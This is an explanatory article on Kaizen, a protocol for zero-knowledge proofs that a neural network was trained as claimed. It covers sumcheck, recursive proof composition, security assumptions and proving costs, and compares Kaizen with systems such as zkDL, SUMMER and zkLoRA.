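# Kaizen: zero-knowledge proofs of training for deep neural networks

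## What a zero-knowledge proof of training claims

A zero-knowledge proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a machine-learning model was produced by running a stated training procedure on a particular dataset. It reveals neither the dataset nor the model. One possible use is in health insurance. Under the US Affordable Care Act, an insurer may set premiums based only on location, age, tobacco use, plan category and whether the plan covers dependents. An insurer might tell an auditor that it trained its pricing model on records with only these fields, using an ordinary procedure that it describes in full. The auditor could check this by repeating the training and comparing the results, but would need access to private records and a model that is a trade secret. Policharla (2024) points out in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* that companies would be unwilling to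 open both to an auditor, which is typically a for-profit firm paid by the company it audits.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Kasra Abbaszadeh, Christodoulos Pappas, Dimitrios Papadopoulos and Jonathan Katz, ACM CCS 2024) presents Kaizen, a protocol for producing such proofs. A developer trains a network step by step and, after each step, produces a short proof that covers all of the training so far. The developer is the prover, who makes the claim, and the auditor is the verifier, who checks it.

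### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, its weights. To train it, the developer starts from some initial weights and improves them in many small steps. Each step uses a few examples from the dataset, a mini-batch. The developer runs the network on these examples, measures how wrong its outputs are with a loss function, and computes the gradient G, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. Then every weight moves a little the other way:

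W' = W − ηG

W is the current weights, W' is the new weights, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. One such update is called an iteration.

A simple model might have a single weight w, starting at 2, and predict y as wx. For a training example with x = 2 and y = 6, it predicts 4, so the squared error is 4. The gradient is 2x(wx − y) = −8, so with a learning rate of η = 0.1 the new weight is 2 + 0.8 = 2.8. The model now predicts 5.6, and the squared error drops to 0.16. With a mini-batch, the developer averages the gradients of all its examples. In a deep network, computing the gradient takes much more work because it requires a forward pass through every layer to get the outputs and a backward pass to trace the error to each weight.

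The current weights, the mini-batch and the learning rate determine the updated weights W', so one can prove that an iteration was computed correctly. The initial weights and the order of the examples are still random, since developers usually shuffle the data into batches and may shuffle again after each pass. A program can derive all these choices from one short number, the seed. Different seeds give different models even with the same data and procedure, so a claim about training is complete only if it also fixes the randomness.

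### Commitments and proofs

The auditor in the insurance case can hold the developer to a particular dataset or set of weights by using a commitment, a short string that fixes the data or weights without revealing them. In a simple version, the developer runs the dataset and a secret random string through a cryptographic hash function and publishes the result. The commitment is binding, meaning the developer cannot later find a different dataset that fits the published string, and hiding, meaning nobody can learn the dataset from it.

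A zero-knowledge proof concerns a public statement and a secret, called the witness, that makes the statement true. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier. Soundness means that a prover with feasible computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted, however the prover cheats. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. Cryptographers define this last property precisely using a simulator, a program that produces proofs without access to the witness. If nobody can tell these proofs from real ones, then a real proof cannot carry information about the witness.

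Many proofs of training are also meant to be succinct, meaning much shorter and much faster to check than the training itself. Zero knowledge does not guarantee this, because a zero-knowledge proof can still be as long as the computation. An auditor with modest hardware would struggle to check a proof of that length.

### Why the numbers must be integers

These proof systems check an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications in a finite field, rather than a program as it runs on a graphics chip. A finite field here is the set of whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, for some large prime q, with sums and products wrapping around at q. Arithmetic in the field is exact, and a random test can catch errors with little computation. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so in a field with about 2^128 elements, comparing them at one random point will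 almost certainly reveal the difference. Sumcheck, the protocol at the core of Kaizen, depends on this fact.

Neural networks, however, normally train on floating-point numbers, which consist of a few significant digits and an exponent and are rounded after each operation. The field has no rounding operation, so proofs usually use fixed-point arithmetic, which represents a real number as a scaled integer. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023), the paper that Policharla co-wrote and summarises, represents a number a as a · 2^m, where m is the number of binary digits kept after the point. It uses the upper half of the field for negative numbers.

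With m = 4, the number 1.5 becomes 24 and 2.25 becomes 36. Their product in the field is 864, which includes the scaling factor of 16 twice. Dividing by 16 gives 54, which represents 3.375. This division leaves no remainder, but in general the prover has to cut off the last m bits after a multiplication, and a field has no operation for truncating or rounding. It also has no test for whether a number is positive, which the common activation function ReLU needs at every neuron. Garg and colleagues say that having to translate such steps into additions and multiplications is one of the main reasons general-purpose proof systems handle training poorly.

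Using fixed-point numbers also changes which training procedure the proof covers. Garg and colleagues prove a slightly modified procedure that uses fixed-point numbers and replaces the smooth curve of logistic regression with three straight pieces. They cite earlier work in which such changes did little harm to accuracy, and they expect that proving the unmodified procedure would take the prover more computation. The page *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, by the developer of zkDL, another system for proving the training of deep networks, lists deep learning in fixed-point arithmetic as a topic for future research. If the insurer has already trained its model in ordinary floating point, it cannot prove that those exact weights are the output of a fixed-point procedure. It has to train in fixed-point arithmetic and use the resulting weights.

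### The statement

Garg and colleagues introduced the term "zero-knowledge proof of training", or zkPoT, and their version of the claim runs as follows. The prover holds a dataset D that fits the commitment c_D and a model M that fits the commitment c_M, and the training algorithm L, run on D, yields M. In their formal definition, the algorithm takes data and randomness as inputs and returns a model:

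M = L(D, r)

The verifier takes the two commitments and the proof, and answers with accept or reject. The parts of the statement divide like this:

| Part of the statement | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|
| Training algorithm, architecture, learning rate, batch size | All of it |
| Dataset | A commitment |
| Final weights | A commitment |
| Intermediate weights and gradients | At most commitments |

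Abbaszadeh and colleagues define a zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT) as a proof that a party correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, which reveals nothing else about either. In Kaizen, the prover commits to the new weights and generates a new proof at the end of every iteration.

Published definitions of soundness differ in strength. Garg and colleagues assume an honest commitment to the data and the randomness, and require that no cheating prover can then pass off a different model as the result. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers proofs of training for the decision-tree method XGBoost, uses a stronger requirement called knowledge soundness, under which any prover who produces a valid proof must know a suitable dataset and the model that follows from it. Cryptographers define "know" to mean that an algorithm can extract the secret from any successful prover. The difference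 matters to an auditor because, in the insurance case, the developer makes the commitment, and the auditor has no independent reason to think the developer made it properly.

Garg and colleagues also specify how the seed and the number of iterations are handled. They put the randomness into the same commitment as the data, and note that the verifier can generate it instead, which keeps the prover from choosing it maliciously. They include the number of iterations in the specifications that the verifier receives. The abstract of Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, does not mention a seed. It says that the prover need not fix the number of iterations in advance, but does not say whether the verifier learns that number.

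A developer who can choose the seed freely could train a hundred models on the same data, keep the one whose behaviour it likes best, and give a valid proof for that run. Choosing when to stop training would allow similar selection. An auditor would therefore want the public statement to include the iteration count, and would want either to supply the seed or to have the developer commit to it before training starts.

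Once the verifier accepts, it knows that the model committed to in c_M is what the public algorithm produces from the data committed to in c_D. It does not know whether the model performs well. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts proofs of training, proofs of a model's accuracy on test data, and proofs that a given output came from a given model in separate categories. The verifier also does not know what the dataset contains. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of a bank that suspects a financial-technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. A zkPoT would show that the company's weights follow from the dataset it committed to, but not whether that dataset includes the bank's records.

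However, the prover can use the commitments in further proofs. The insurer could prove that the dataset committed to in c_D contains only the permitted fields, and could later attach to each quotation a proof that the model committed to in c_M produced it. Without the quotation proofs, the insurer could prove the training of one model and price its policies with another.

### What earlier work left open

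According to Abbaszadeh and colleagues, an ideal zkPoT has provable security and privacy, a succinct proof that is quick to verify, and a prover efficient enough for practical use. Provable security means that the guarantees follow mathematically from stated assumptions. This distinguishes a zkPoT from proof-of-learning, in which a verifier re-runs selected steps of a training record. Older techniques can meet any one of these requirements, but meeting all three together is difficult.

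General-purpose proof systems can, in theory, prove any computation, including training. The best-known family, zk-SNARKs, produces very short proofs, but Garg and colleagues estimate that generating one takes at least a thousand times as long as the training itself. Most such systems also need to hold the complete record of the computation in working memory. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier attempt with a system called Ligero++, which ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine after 2,000 training examples. That attempt used linear regression, one of the simplest models, and proved only that the final model fitted the data well, not how the developer had arrived at it.

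By contrast, a technique called MPC-in-the-head is fast and handles truncation well, but in its classical form the proof is as large as the computation. The prover simulates a group of parties that compute jointly on fragments of the secret data, commits to each party's record, and opens a few randomly chosen records for the verifier to inspect.

Garg and colleagues combined the two, using MPC-in-the-head for truncations and comparisons and SNARK techniques for additions and multiplications. They built a proof for logistic regression, which makes a yes-or-no prediction from a weighted sum of features, and tested it on a 4 GB dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. The prover spent 3,690 seconds on data checks that it can reuse for other models and 518 seconds on the part that depends on the model. The verifier took less than half a minute. They estimated the whole proof at less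 than 350 MB, including a preparatory phase whose running time they did not measure.

The training itself took about one second, and proving it took about 4,000 times as long. Part of that gap comes from the arithmetic, since the same training took 11.5 seconds in a 128-bit field, and proving took about 370 times as long as that. The method was a real improvement on Ligero++. Garg and colleagues saw no fundamental barrier to extending it to convolutional networks, but they left that work to others. Their proof also still grows with the number of records.

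Earlier systems had also proved the training of neural networks. According to Peng and colleagues, VeriML and zkMLaaS reduce the work by proving only some iterations, which the verifier picks after the prover has committed to the training record. A prover who cheats in one iteration out of many thousands therefore has a fair chance of going undetected. zkDL proves entire updates of networks with 10 million parameters, which its developer says takes about a minute per update. It saves time by proving layers and iterations in parallel, but the prover must already have run those iterations and kept a record of them.

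Kaizen is designed to produce a proof that covers every iteration of a deep network's training and that the developer can extend as training continues. The proof's size and verification time do not depend on the number of iterations. Abbaszadeh and colleagues achieve this through recursive composition, in which each new proof also certifies that the previous one was valid. An earlier definition by Garg and colleagues requires only that the proof grow more slowly than the training time, and it lets the verifier's work grow in proportion to that time.

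## How Kaizen proves a training run

Kaizen combines a proof system for a single iteration of gradient descent with a method for merging the proofs of successive iterations into one. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, a survey by Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023), the proof system for a single iteration handles both linear and non-linear operations with existing methods. The survey does not specify which ones, but there are only a few standard methods for each type of operation, and papers on other systems describe them well.

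### What one iteration computes

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. In a linear layer, X holds the inputs, with one row for each example in the mini-batch, and W holds the weights. The forward pass computes the outputs

Z = XW

The backward pass later delivers to this layer a matrix E, which gives the rate at which the loss rises with each entry of Z. The layer uses E in two more products:

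G = XᵀE

E' = EWᵀ

The raised T means rows and columns swap places. G is the gradient for the layer's weights, and the layer below uses E' in its backward step. The updated weights are W' = W − ηG. An iteration therefore requires three matrix products and one subtraction per linear layer, plus the non-linear steps between layers.

Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about a billion multiplications by the textbook method. The verifier cannot repeat this work because it takes too much computation and the matrices are secret.

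### Checking a matrix product at one point

The verifier can instead check a product at a single random point, once the matrices have become polynomials. Suppose a table has 2^k entries, so that k bits are enough to number them. Its multilinear extension is the only polynomial in k variables that has degree at most one in each variable and equals the table's entry whenever the variables are the bits of that entry's position. For a 2 × 2 matrix M, with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, it is

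M̃(r,s) = (1−r)(1−s)·M₀₀ + (1−r)s·M₀₁ + r(1−s)·M₁₀ + rs·M₁₁

Setting r and s to 0 or 1 gives one entry of the matrix. Other values give a mixture of all four entries, so changing any entry changes the polynomial's value at almost every point.

If C = AB, the extensions satisfy

C̃(r,s) = Σ_b Ã(r,b)·B̃(b,s)

where b runs over the positions 0 and 1. When r and s are bits, this is the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices. Both sides have degree at most one in r and in s, and only one such polynomial fits the table, so they are equal everywhere.

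Take a field with 101 elements and these matrices:

A = [[1,2],[3,4]], B = [[5,6],[7,8]], C = [[19,22],[43,50]]

After the prover has fixed all three, the verifier picks r = 2 and s = 3. The formula gives C̃(2,3) = 38 − 66 − 172 + 300 = 100. Since Ã(2,0) = 5, Ã(2,1) = 6, B̃(0,3) = 8 and B̃(1,3) = 10, the claim is that 100 = 5·8 + 6·10.

Sumcheck replaces this sum with a check at one point. The prover lets b take any value t in the field and sends the polynomial

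g(t) = (5 + t)(8 + 2t) = 40 + 18t + 2t²

in its multiplied-out form. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. It then picks a random t, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144, which is 43 modulo 101. What remains is to check that Ã(2,4)·B̃(4,3) is also 43.

For this, the verifier needs two values of secret polynomials. The prover supplies them using a polynomial commitment, which binds the prover to a polynomial and lets it later prove the polynomial's value at a chosen point (called opening the commitment). Here the opened values are 9 and 16, and 9·16 = 144 ≡ 43, so the verifier accepts.

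Suppose the prover changes the last entry of C from 50 to 51. This adds rs = 6 to C̃(2,3), so the claimed sum becomes 106, or 5 modulo 101. The honest g no longer passes the first check. The prover could instead send 40 + 24t + 2t², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. But at t = 4, this polynomial gives 168 ≡ 67, while the openings still multiply to 43.

Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the false claim would pass for at most two of the 101 possible values of t. It would also pass if r or s were 0, because the added term rs would then be 0. The total chance of it passing is just under 4%. In a field with about 2^128 elements, the chance is about one in 2^126.

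Sumcheck needs one round for each bit of the position b, so larger matrices need more rounds. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns needs ten, and the prover sends three numbers in each. According to Xing and colleagues, SafetyNets, the first system to verify neural networks this way, has a matrix protocol in which the prover's extra work grows only as n² for n × n matrices. Textbook multiplication takes n³ steps, so the proof adds relatively little work for large matrices.

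### From the new weights back to the data

In the example, the prover had committed to every matrix. Doing this for a whole iteration would be expensive, because a deep network produces a large matrix at each layer in both passes. The GKR protocol, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, makes most of these commitments unnecessary. When a sumcheck ends with a claim about an intermediate matrix, the prover does not open a commitment to that matrix. It runs another sumcheck on the step that produced it. In a training iteration, the claims pass through the network like this:

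1. The verifier picks a random point, and the prover opens the commitment to the new weights W' there. Since W' = W − ηG, this leaves a claim about the old weights and a claim about the gradient G.
2. Because G = XᵀE, a sumcheck turns the claim about G into one about the layer's inputs X and one about E.
3. E came from the layer above, so further sumchecks follow the backward pass up to the loss.
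4. The loss depends on the network's outputs and the correct answers. From the outputs, sumchecks follow the forward pass back down until the remaining claims concern only the mini-batch and the old weights.

The prover then opens the commitments to the data and the old weights at the remaining points. If any step of the iteration was wrong, at least one opening will almost certainly fail to match.

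The same matrix can appear in several steps. The old weights W, for example, are used in the forward product, the backward product and the update, which leaves three claims about W at different points. A prover can combine such claims using random coefficients and prove them together. Xing and colleagues describe this technique in VPNNT, another sumcheck-based system for proving training.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar chain for large language models. At each layer, the prover turns a claim about the output into a claim about the input and a claim about the weights. The auditor checks that each input claim is identical to the output claim of the layer below. The system proves how well a committed model performs on test sequences that the auditor chooses, not how the developer trained it, so it needs only the forward pass. Kaizen also has to prove the backward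 pass and the update.

The prover must also show that the mini-batch came from the committed dataset. A common approach is to commit to the whole dataset as one table in which the first bits of each position give the batch number. Setting the first variables of the table's polynomial to the bits of a batch's number gives the polynomial for that batch alone. The prover can then open the dataset's commitment directly, and the verifier knows which batch the value came from.

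The prover's speed depends on how efficiently it runs these sumchecks. *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhang, 2023) presents Libra, a system in which the prover's work is proportional to the number of gates in the circuit. For circuits with a regular structure, the proof size grows with the circuit's depth times the logarithm of its size. Peng and colleagues write that Kaizen adapts its sumchecks to the algebraic structure of gradient updates, which reduces the work of proving each iteration.

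Sumcheck alone is not zero-knowledge, because the polynomial 40 + 18t + 2t² and the opened values 9 and 16 depend on the secret matrices. Libra hides such information by adding small random polynomials that the prover committed to beforehand. The verifier sees only the masked polynomials and can still check the sums. The polynomial commitment must be zero-knowledge too, so that opening it at one point reveals nothing about its other values.

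### Convolutions, ReLU, softmax and rounding

Image networks use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across an image and compute a weighted sum at each position. A prover could write this as a large matrix product, but zkCNN, a system for proving the outputs of convolutional networks, uses a cheaper method based on the fast Fourier transform (FFT). The transform turns a convolution into an entry-by-entry multiplication:

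X * W = IFFT(FFT(X) ⊙ FFT(W))

Here * is convolution, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and IFFT reverses the transform. According to Xing and colleagues, zkCNN proves both transforms with sumcheck, and the prover's added work grows more slowly than the work of computing the convolution directly. The gradients of a convolution are also convolutions, so the method works for the backward pass too.

Rounding after a fixed-point multiplication requires a different kind of check. Suppose the product is 870 and the scaling factor is 16. The prover supplies the quotient 54 and the remainder 6, and the circuit checks that 870 = 54·16 + 6. It must also check that the remainder lies between 0 and 15 and that the quotient is small. Without the check on the quotient, the prover could claim a remainder of 5 and supply the field element that gives 865 when multiplied by 16, which would be an enormous number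 unrelated to the correct result.

A circuit can check that a number is small by having the prover supply its bits. Each bit b must satisfy b² = b, which only 0 and 1 do, and the bits, each multiplied by its power of two, must add up to the number. The same method handles ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If v lies between −2^(k−1) and 2^(k−1) − 1, the circuit writes v + 2^(k−1) in k bits. The top bit is 1 exactly when v is at least zero, so multiplying v by this bit gives ReLU(v). In the backward pass, the circuit multiplies the matching entry of E by the same bit.

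Every neuron then needs dozens of extra values, so non-linear steps take a lot of computation to prove even though they are a small part of the original computation. Alternatively, the prover and the verifier can agree on a public lookup table of all permitted input-output pairs, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. Xing and colleagues report that one such system, by Hao and colleagues, ran 50 to 179 times faster than Mystique, an earlier system that converts numbers into bits.

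Softmax, which turns a network's final outputs into probabilities, requires exponentials and a division:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The prover can take the exponentials from a table. For the division, the circuit checks that pᵢ times the sum of the exponentials equals exp(zᵢ), apart from a small rounding remainder. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the outputs is the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct class, so the circuit does not need to compute the logarithm in the loss.

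### Joining the iterations

If the developer kept a separate proof for each iteration, the total proof size and the verifier's work would grow with the length of training. Kaizen avoids this through recursive composition, which in this form has the name incrementally verifiable computation (IVC). After iteration i, the developer has weights Wᵢ and a proof πᵢ of two facts:

- One correct iteration turns Wᵢ₋₁ into Wᵢ.
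- The developer has a proof πᵢ₋₁ for Wᵢ₋₁ that the verifier would accept.

The developer proves the second fact by writing the verifier's program as additions and multiplications in the same circuit as the training step. The third proof shows that iteration 3 was correct and that the second proof was valid. The second proof does the same for iteration 2 and the first proof, and so on back to the committed initial weights. The verifier therefore needs to check only the latest proof.

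The circuit for iteration 10,000 contains one training step and one copy of the verifier, just like the circuit for iteration 10, so the proof stays the same size. This works only if checking a proof takes much less computation than the circuit it covers, since otherwise each circuit would be larger than the one before.

The developer therefore doesn't need to fix the number of iterations in advance. It can stop after any iteration and have a complete proof, or continue later from the latest weights and proof without keeping the older ones.

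### Why checking commitments is expensive

At every iteration, the developer has to prove the verifier's computation as well as the training step. The sumcheck part of that computation is small because it mostly evaluates short polynomials and compares numbers. Most of the difficulty comes from the polynomial commitments, which use cryptographic operations that run quickly on an ordinary processor but are hard to express in an arithmetic circuit.

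Some commitment schemes use elliptic curves, whose arithmetic often takes place in a different field from the circuit's, so the circuit has to emulate one field inside another. Other schemes store the data in a hash tree, and checking an opening means recomputing many paths through it. Zhang reports that Virgo, a hash-based successor to Libra, took 53 seconds to prove the computation of a hash tree with 256 leaves. Such a tree needs 511 evaluations of SHA-256, so each took about a tenth of a second to prove. At that rate, proving that a verifier had checked 1,000 paths of 20 hashes each would take more than half an hour. Hash functions better suited to arithmetic circuits can reduce this time, but the number of hashes remains a problem.

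Aggregation lets the prover combine several openings into one. Suppose the prover claims that f(z) = y and g(z) = v for two committed polynomials. The verifier picks a random number ρ, and the prover needs to prove only that

(f + ρg)(z) = y + ρv

If either claim is false, this equation holds for at most one value of ρ. If the claims are about different points, another sumcheck can first reduce them to claims about the same point.

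In a recursive proof, the circuit can use this idea to postpone the expensive check. At each iteration, it combines the new claims with a claim carried over from earlier ones and passes the result on. The verifier checks an opening only for the final combined claim. Halo, a recursive proof system from 2019, introduced this approach using commitments that can be added together directly. Hash-based commitments can't be added this way, so the prover has to commit to the combined polynomial separately and prove that it was combined correctly.

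Abbaszadeh and colleagues developed aggregatable polynomial commitments for Kaizen to reduce the overhead of recursion. They also developed a general framework for composing GKR-style proofs. Xing and colleagues call the commitment technique an aggregation scheme for polynomials in several variables, and mention further optimisations specific to sumcheck. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research connecting cryptography and AI, also identifies better composition across many training steps as Kaizen's contribution.

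### What the security depends on

Soundness depends on the polynomial commitment being binding. A prover who could open the same commitment to two different values at one point could get a false claim accepted. Different types of scheme rely on different assumptions for binding. Many elliptic-curve schemes assume that certain algebraic problems are hard, but a large quantum computer could solve them. Some also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from a secret and then destroys the secret, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs.

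Virgo needs no trusted setup and relies on collision-resistant hash functions. Zhang describes it as plausibly secure against quantum computers. Kaizen's reference list includes two other hash-based systems, Orion and Brakedown, but its abstract does not identify the scheme it uses or the assumptions behind its security proof.

The usual security argument for recursive proofs shows that the prover knows a valid training history by extracting the latest step from the prover, then the step before it, and so on. The computation needed for extraction can multiply at each level, so the argument strictly covers only a limited number of steps. Designers of recursive systems generally assume that the guarantee also holds for longer chains.

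The prover must also be unable to predict the verifier's random choices. In the worked example, a dishonest prover who knew that t would be 4 could send 29 + 46t + 2t². Modulo 101, its values at 0 and 1 add up to the false claim of 106, and its value at t = 4 is the expected 43. In an interactive proof, the verifier prevents this by choosing t after receiving the polynomial.

In a recursive proof, the circuit checks a finished proof, so a live verifier can't supply random choices at each iteration. The standard solution is the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which the prover computes each random choice by hashing the messages so far. Changing the polynomial then changes t unpredictably. Security proofs for this method usually treat the hash function as perfectly random. The circuit must compute an actual hash function, so the security of the whole chain depends partly on the assumption that this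 function is a good enough substitute for a random one.

Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025) that this assumption can fail for a standard GKR-based proof system. For any hash function, they construct a circuit for which a prover can produce an accepted proof of a false statement. The circuit computes the hash function itself, which lets the prover anticipate the supposedly random choices. They also show how to turn any circuit into another that computes the same function but lets a prover produce accepted proofs of false statements.

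This attack uses specially built circuits, and it does not show that a circuit for ordinary gradient descent is vulnerable or that Kaizen is broken. But a dishonest developer might supply a circuit that correctly computes gradient descent but has a hidden weakness, so an auditor should generate the circuit independently or inspect how it was built. One possible precaution is to allow only circuits too simple to compute the hash function, but a recursive system that uses Fiat–Shamir cannot do this because its circuit has to compute that function to check the previous proof.

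## What Kaizen costs and how far it scales

Sources report two sets of benchmark figures for Kaizen. Both are for proving one training iteration, on a mini-batch of 16 images, of VGG-11, a convolutional image-recognition network with about 10 million weights. The February 2024 preprint by Abbaszadeh and colleagues reports 22 minutes. Liang and colleagues, who cite the version published at CCS, give 882 seconds, or just under 15 minutes. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza and colleagues, 2025) also gives 15 minutes, along with a different comparison to generic recursive proofs.

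| | Preprint, February 2024 | Published version, as later papers report it |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time per iteration | 22 minutes | 882 seconds |
| Commitment time, listed separately | – | 218 seconds |
| Speed against generic recursion | 43 times faster | 24 times faster |
| Prover memory against generic recursion | At least 224 times less | 27 times less |
| Proof size | 1.36 MB | 1.63 MB |
| Verification time | 103 milliseconds | 130 milliseconds |

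The factors of 24 and 27 come from Scaramuzza and colleagues, and the other figures in the last column from Liang and colleagues.

Generic recursion means a recursive proof system built for any computation. Xing and colleagues say the preprint compares Kaizen with Fractal, Halo and Nova. The preprint's figures imply that generic recursion would take about 16 hours per iteration (43 times 22 minutes), while the later version's figures imply about 6 hours. Kaizen became faster between the two versions, but the generic baseline improved more, so the preprint's factors of 43 and 224 overstate Kaizen's advantage compared with the later version.

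Liang and colleagues define commitment time, here 218 seconds, as the time needed to bind the weights. Kaizen's weights change at every iteration. If the prover must commit to them each time, in addition to the 882 seconds, a full iteration takes a little over 18 minutes.

The version of VGG-11 used to test Kaizen is smaller than the original, which has about 133 million weights. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe Kaizen's model as a simplified version and expect the original to need more proving time and a larger proof. Liang and colleagues found no public implementation of Kaizen, so they used its reported costs instead of measuring them on their own machine.

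### One pass over a small dataset

CIFAR-10, a standard test dataset, has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels. With 16 images per batch, one pass through them takes 3,125 iterations. Proving these iterations one after another would take about 48 days at 22 minutes each, or 33 days at 15 minutes. Including the separate commitment time, the published figures give about 40 days.

Training usually takes many passes over the data. Proving 100 passes would take about 13 years at the preprint's speed, or about 9 years at 15 minutes per iteration.

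Srivastava and colleagues compared Kaizen with their own method, in which an auditor repeats the training and checks that the results match. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with the same batch size, their method took 6 seconds per iteration for training and auditing together, so one pass through the training data would take about five hours. Kaizen took 220 times as long by the preprint's figure of 22 minutes per iteration, or 147 times as long by the later figure of 882 seconds. Their auditor needs access to the data and the model, which Kaizen keeps secret.

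Proof size and verification time do not grow with the number of iterations. The auditor receives a single 1.63 MB proof and checks it in 130 milliseconds. Separate proofs of that size for each of the 3,125 iterations would total about 5 GB and take nearly seven minutes to check. A deeper or wider network may need a larger proof, because the sumchecks would cover more layers or take more rounds.

The prover's total work grows in proportion to the number of training iterations. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) describe this as inherent in any protocol that proves the whole training process. Both they and Liang and colleagues avoid it by not proving every step.

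The work per iteration also grows with the size of the model and the batch. A larger batch means fewer iterations per epoch, so the prover commits to new weights and proves the verifier's computation less often. But the prover still has to prove the forward and backward passes for every image, and it needs more memory because it handles more intermediate values at once.

Several machines could share some of this work. Training has to run in order because each iteration starts from the weights the previous one produced, but a proof of a single iteration needs only the mini-batch and the weights before and after the update. A developer could train first, save the weights after every iteration, and then have several machines prove different iterations at the same time. At four bytes per weight, the saved weights for one pass over CIFAR-10 would take up about 125 GB.

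Merging the proofs is harder to spread across machines. Each Kaizen proof certifies the one before it, so the merging follows the order of training. Some recursive systems instead merge neighbouring proofs in pairs, then merge the results in pairs until one proof remains. This way, 3,125 proofs need only 12 rounds of merging, and the merges within each round can run in parallel. Extra machines would shorten the wait, but each pass would still take at least 33 machine-days of computation.

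### Why proving takes so much longer than training

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) traces the gap to four causes. The first is that AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proof systems based on elliptic curves use field elements of about 256 bits. One multiplication in such a field takes several smaller integer operations, and until very recently provers did not use the tensor cores, the fastest units of AI chips.

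The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, including all activations, gradients and table lookups, whereas a chip doing ordinary training can discard a value after using it. The prover must then commit to much of this data by hashing it or combining it with points on an elliptic curve. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that takes 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to and prove a single polynomial with 2^28 coefficients, about 1.1 GB of data. When the data no longer fits in the chip's memory, the prover also has to move it in and out.

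Speeding up one of these parts therefore helps only until another becomes the bottleneck. Xia and colleagues cite provers that run on graphics chips, where faster sumchecks left the polynomial commitments as the bottleneck. Too little memory can also prevent a proof from finishing. One of their tests, on a model with 13 billion parameters, failed on a chip with 40 GB of memory but finished on one with 80 GB.

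### Other systems for proving training

Other systems have much shorter reported proving times per iteration, but they prove different things. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports less than one second of proving per iteration for an 8-layer network with 10 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 with 64 images per batch. At one second per iteration, proving one pass over CIFAR-10 would take 13 minutes.

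zkDL runs on graphics chips. To prove layers and updates together, the prover commits to the sign and absolute value of each input at every ReLU. These commitments separate the network into independent matrix products, which the prover can then handle in any order. It stacks N products of the same shape, Z⁽ⁿ⁾ = X⁽ⁿ⁾Y⁽ⁿ⁾, and proves a single equation:

Z̃(w,u,v) = Σₙ β(w,n) Σⱼ X̃(n,u,j)·Ỹ(n,j,v)

The verifier picks w at random, and β(w,n) gives each of the N products a weight based on w. A sumcheck over n then reduces them to one ordinary matrix product. Stacking 1,024 products adds only ten rounds, because 1,024 = 2^10.

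The two parties agree on the number of updates beforehand. The commitments also grow with the square root of the amount of data, so the verifier has more to receive and check in a longer run. Kaizen avoids both limits, but its prover has to prove a verifier's computation in every iteration.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how many multiplications it requires. A convolution applies the same weight at many positions in an image, while a fully connected layer uses each weight once per example.

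*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) is closer to Kaizen in what it proves, because it covers a whole training run with one recursive proof. The proof's size and verification time do not depend on the number of iterations. Li and Fan test it on a recurrent network with 12 million parameters. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time, carrying a hidden state forward and using the same weights at each position, so the proof must cover both the forward computation of the hidden state and the backward computation of the gradient across all positions.

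Li and Fan's SUMMER takes 70.1 seconds to prove each iteration, and the verifier checks a 165 KB proof in 20 milliseconds. Its proving time is about a thirteenth of Kaizen's published figure, and its proof is about a tenth of the size. However, Li and Fan trained a different kind of network, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better cryptography and how much from an easier computation. SUMMER uses lookup tables for non-linear functions and merges its proofs and commitments with hash trees. Li and Fan report that it is 8.5 times faster than a generic recursive baseline on the same task and uses 11.6 times less memory.

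VeriLoRA handles far larger models by proving a smaller kind of training. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, the original name of the system, prove low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In this method, a developer leaves the model's weight matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to some of them:

W' = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A is 4,096 × 8 and B is 8 × 4,096, so the developer trains only 65,536 numbers. The forward and backward passes still run through the full model.

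Liao and colleagues used one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory and one example per mini-batch. Proving a training step took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. According to Xia and colleagues, this is about a thousand times as long as running the step without a proof.

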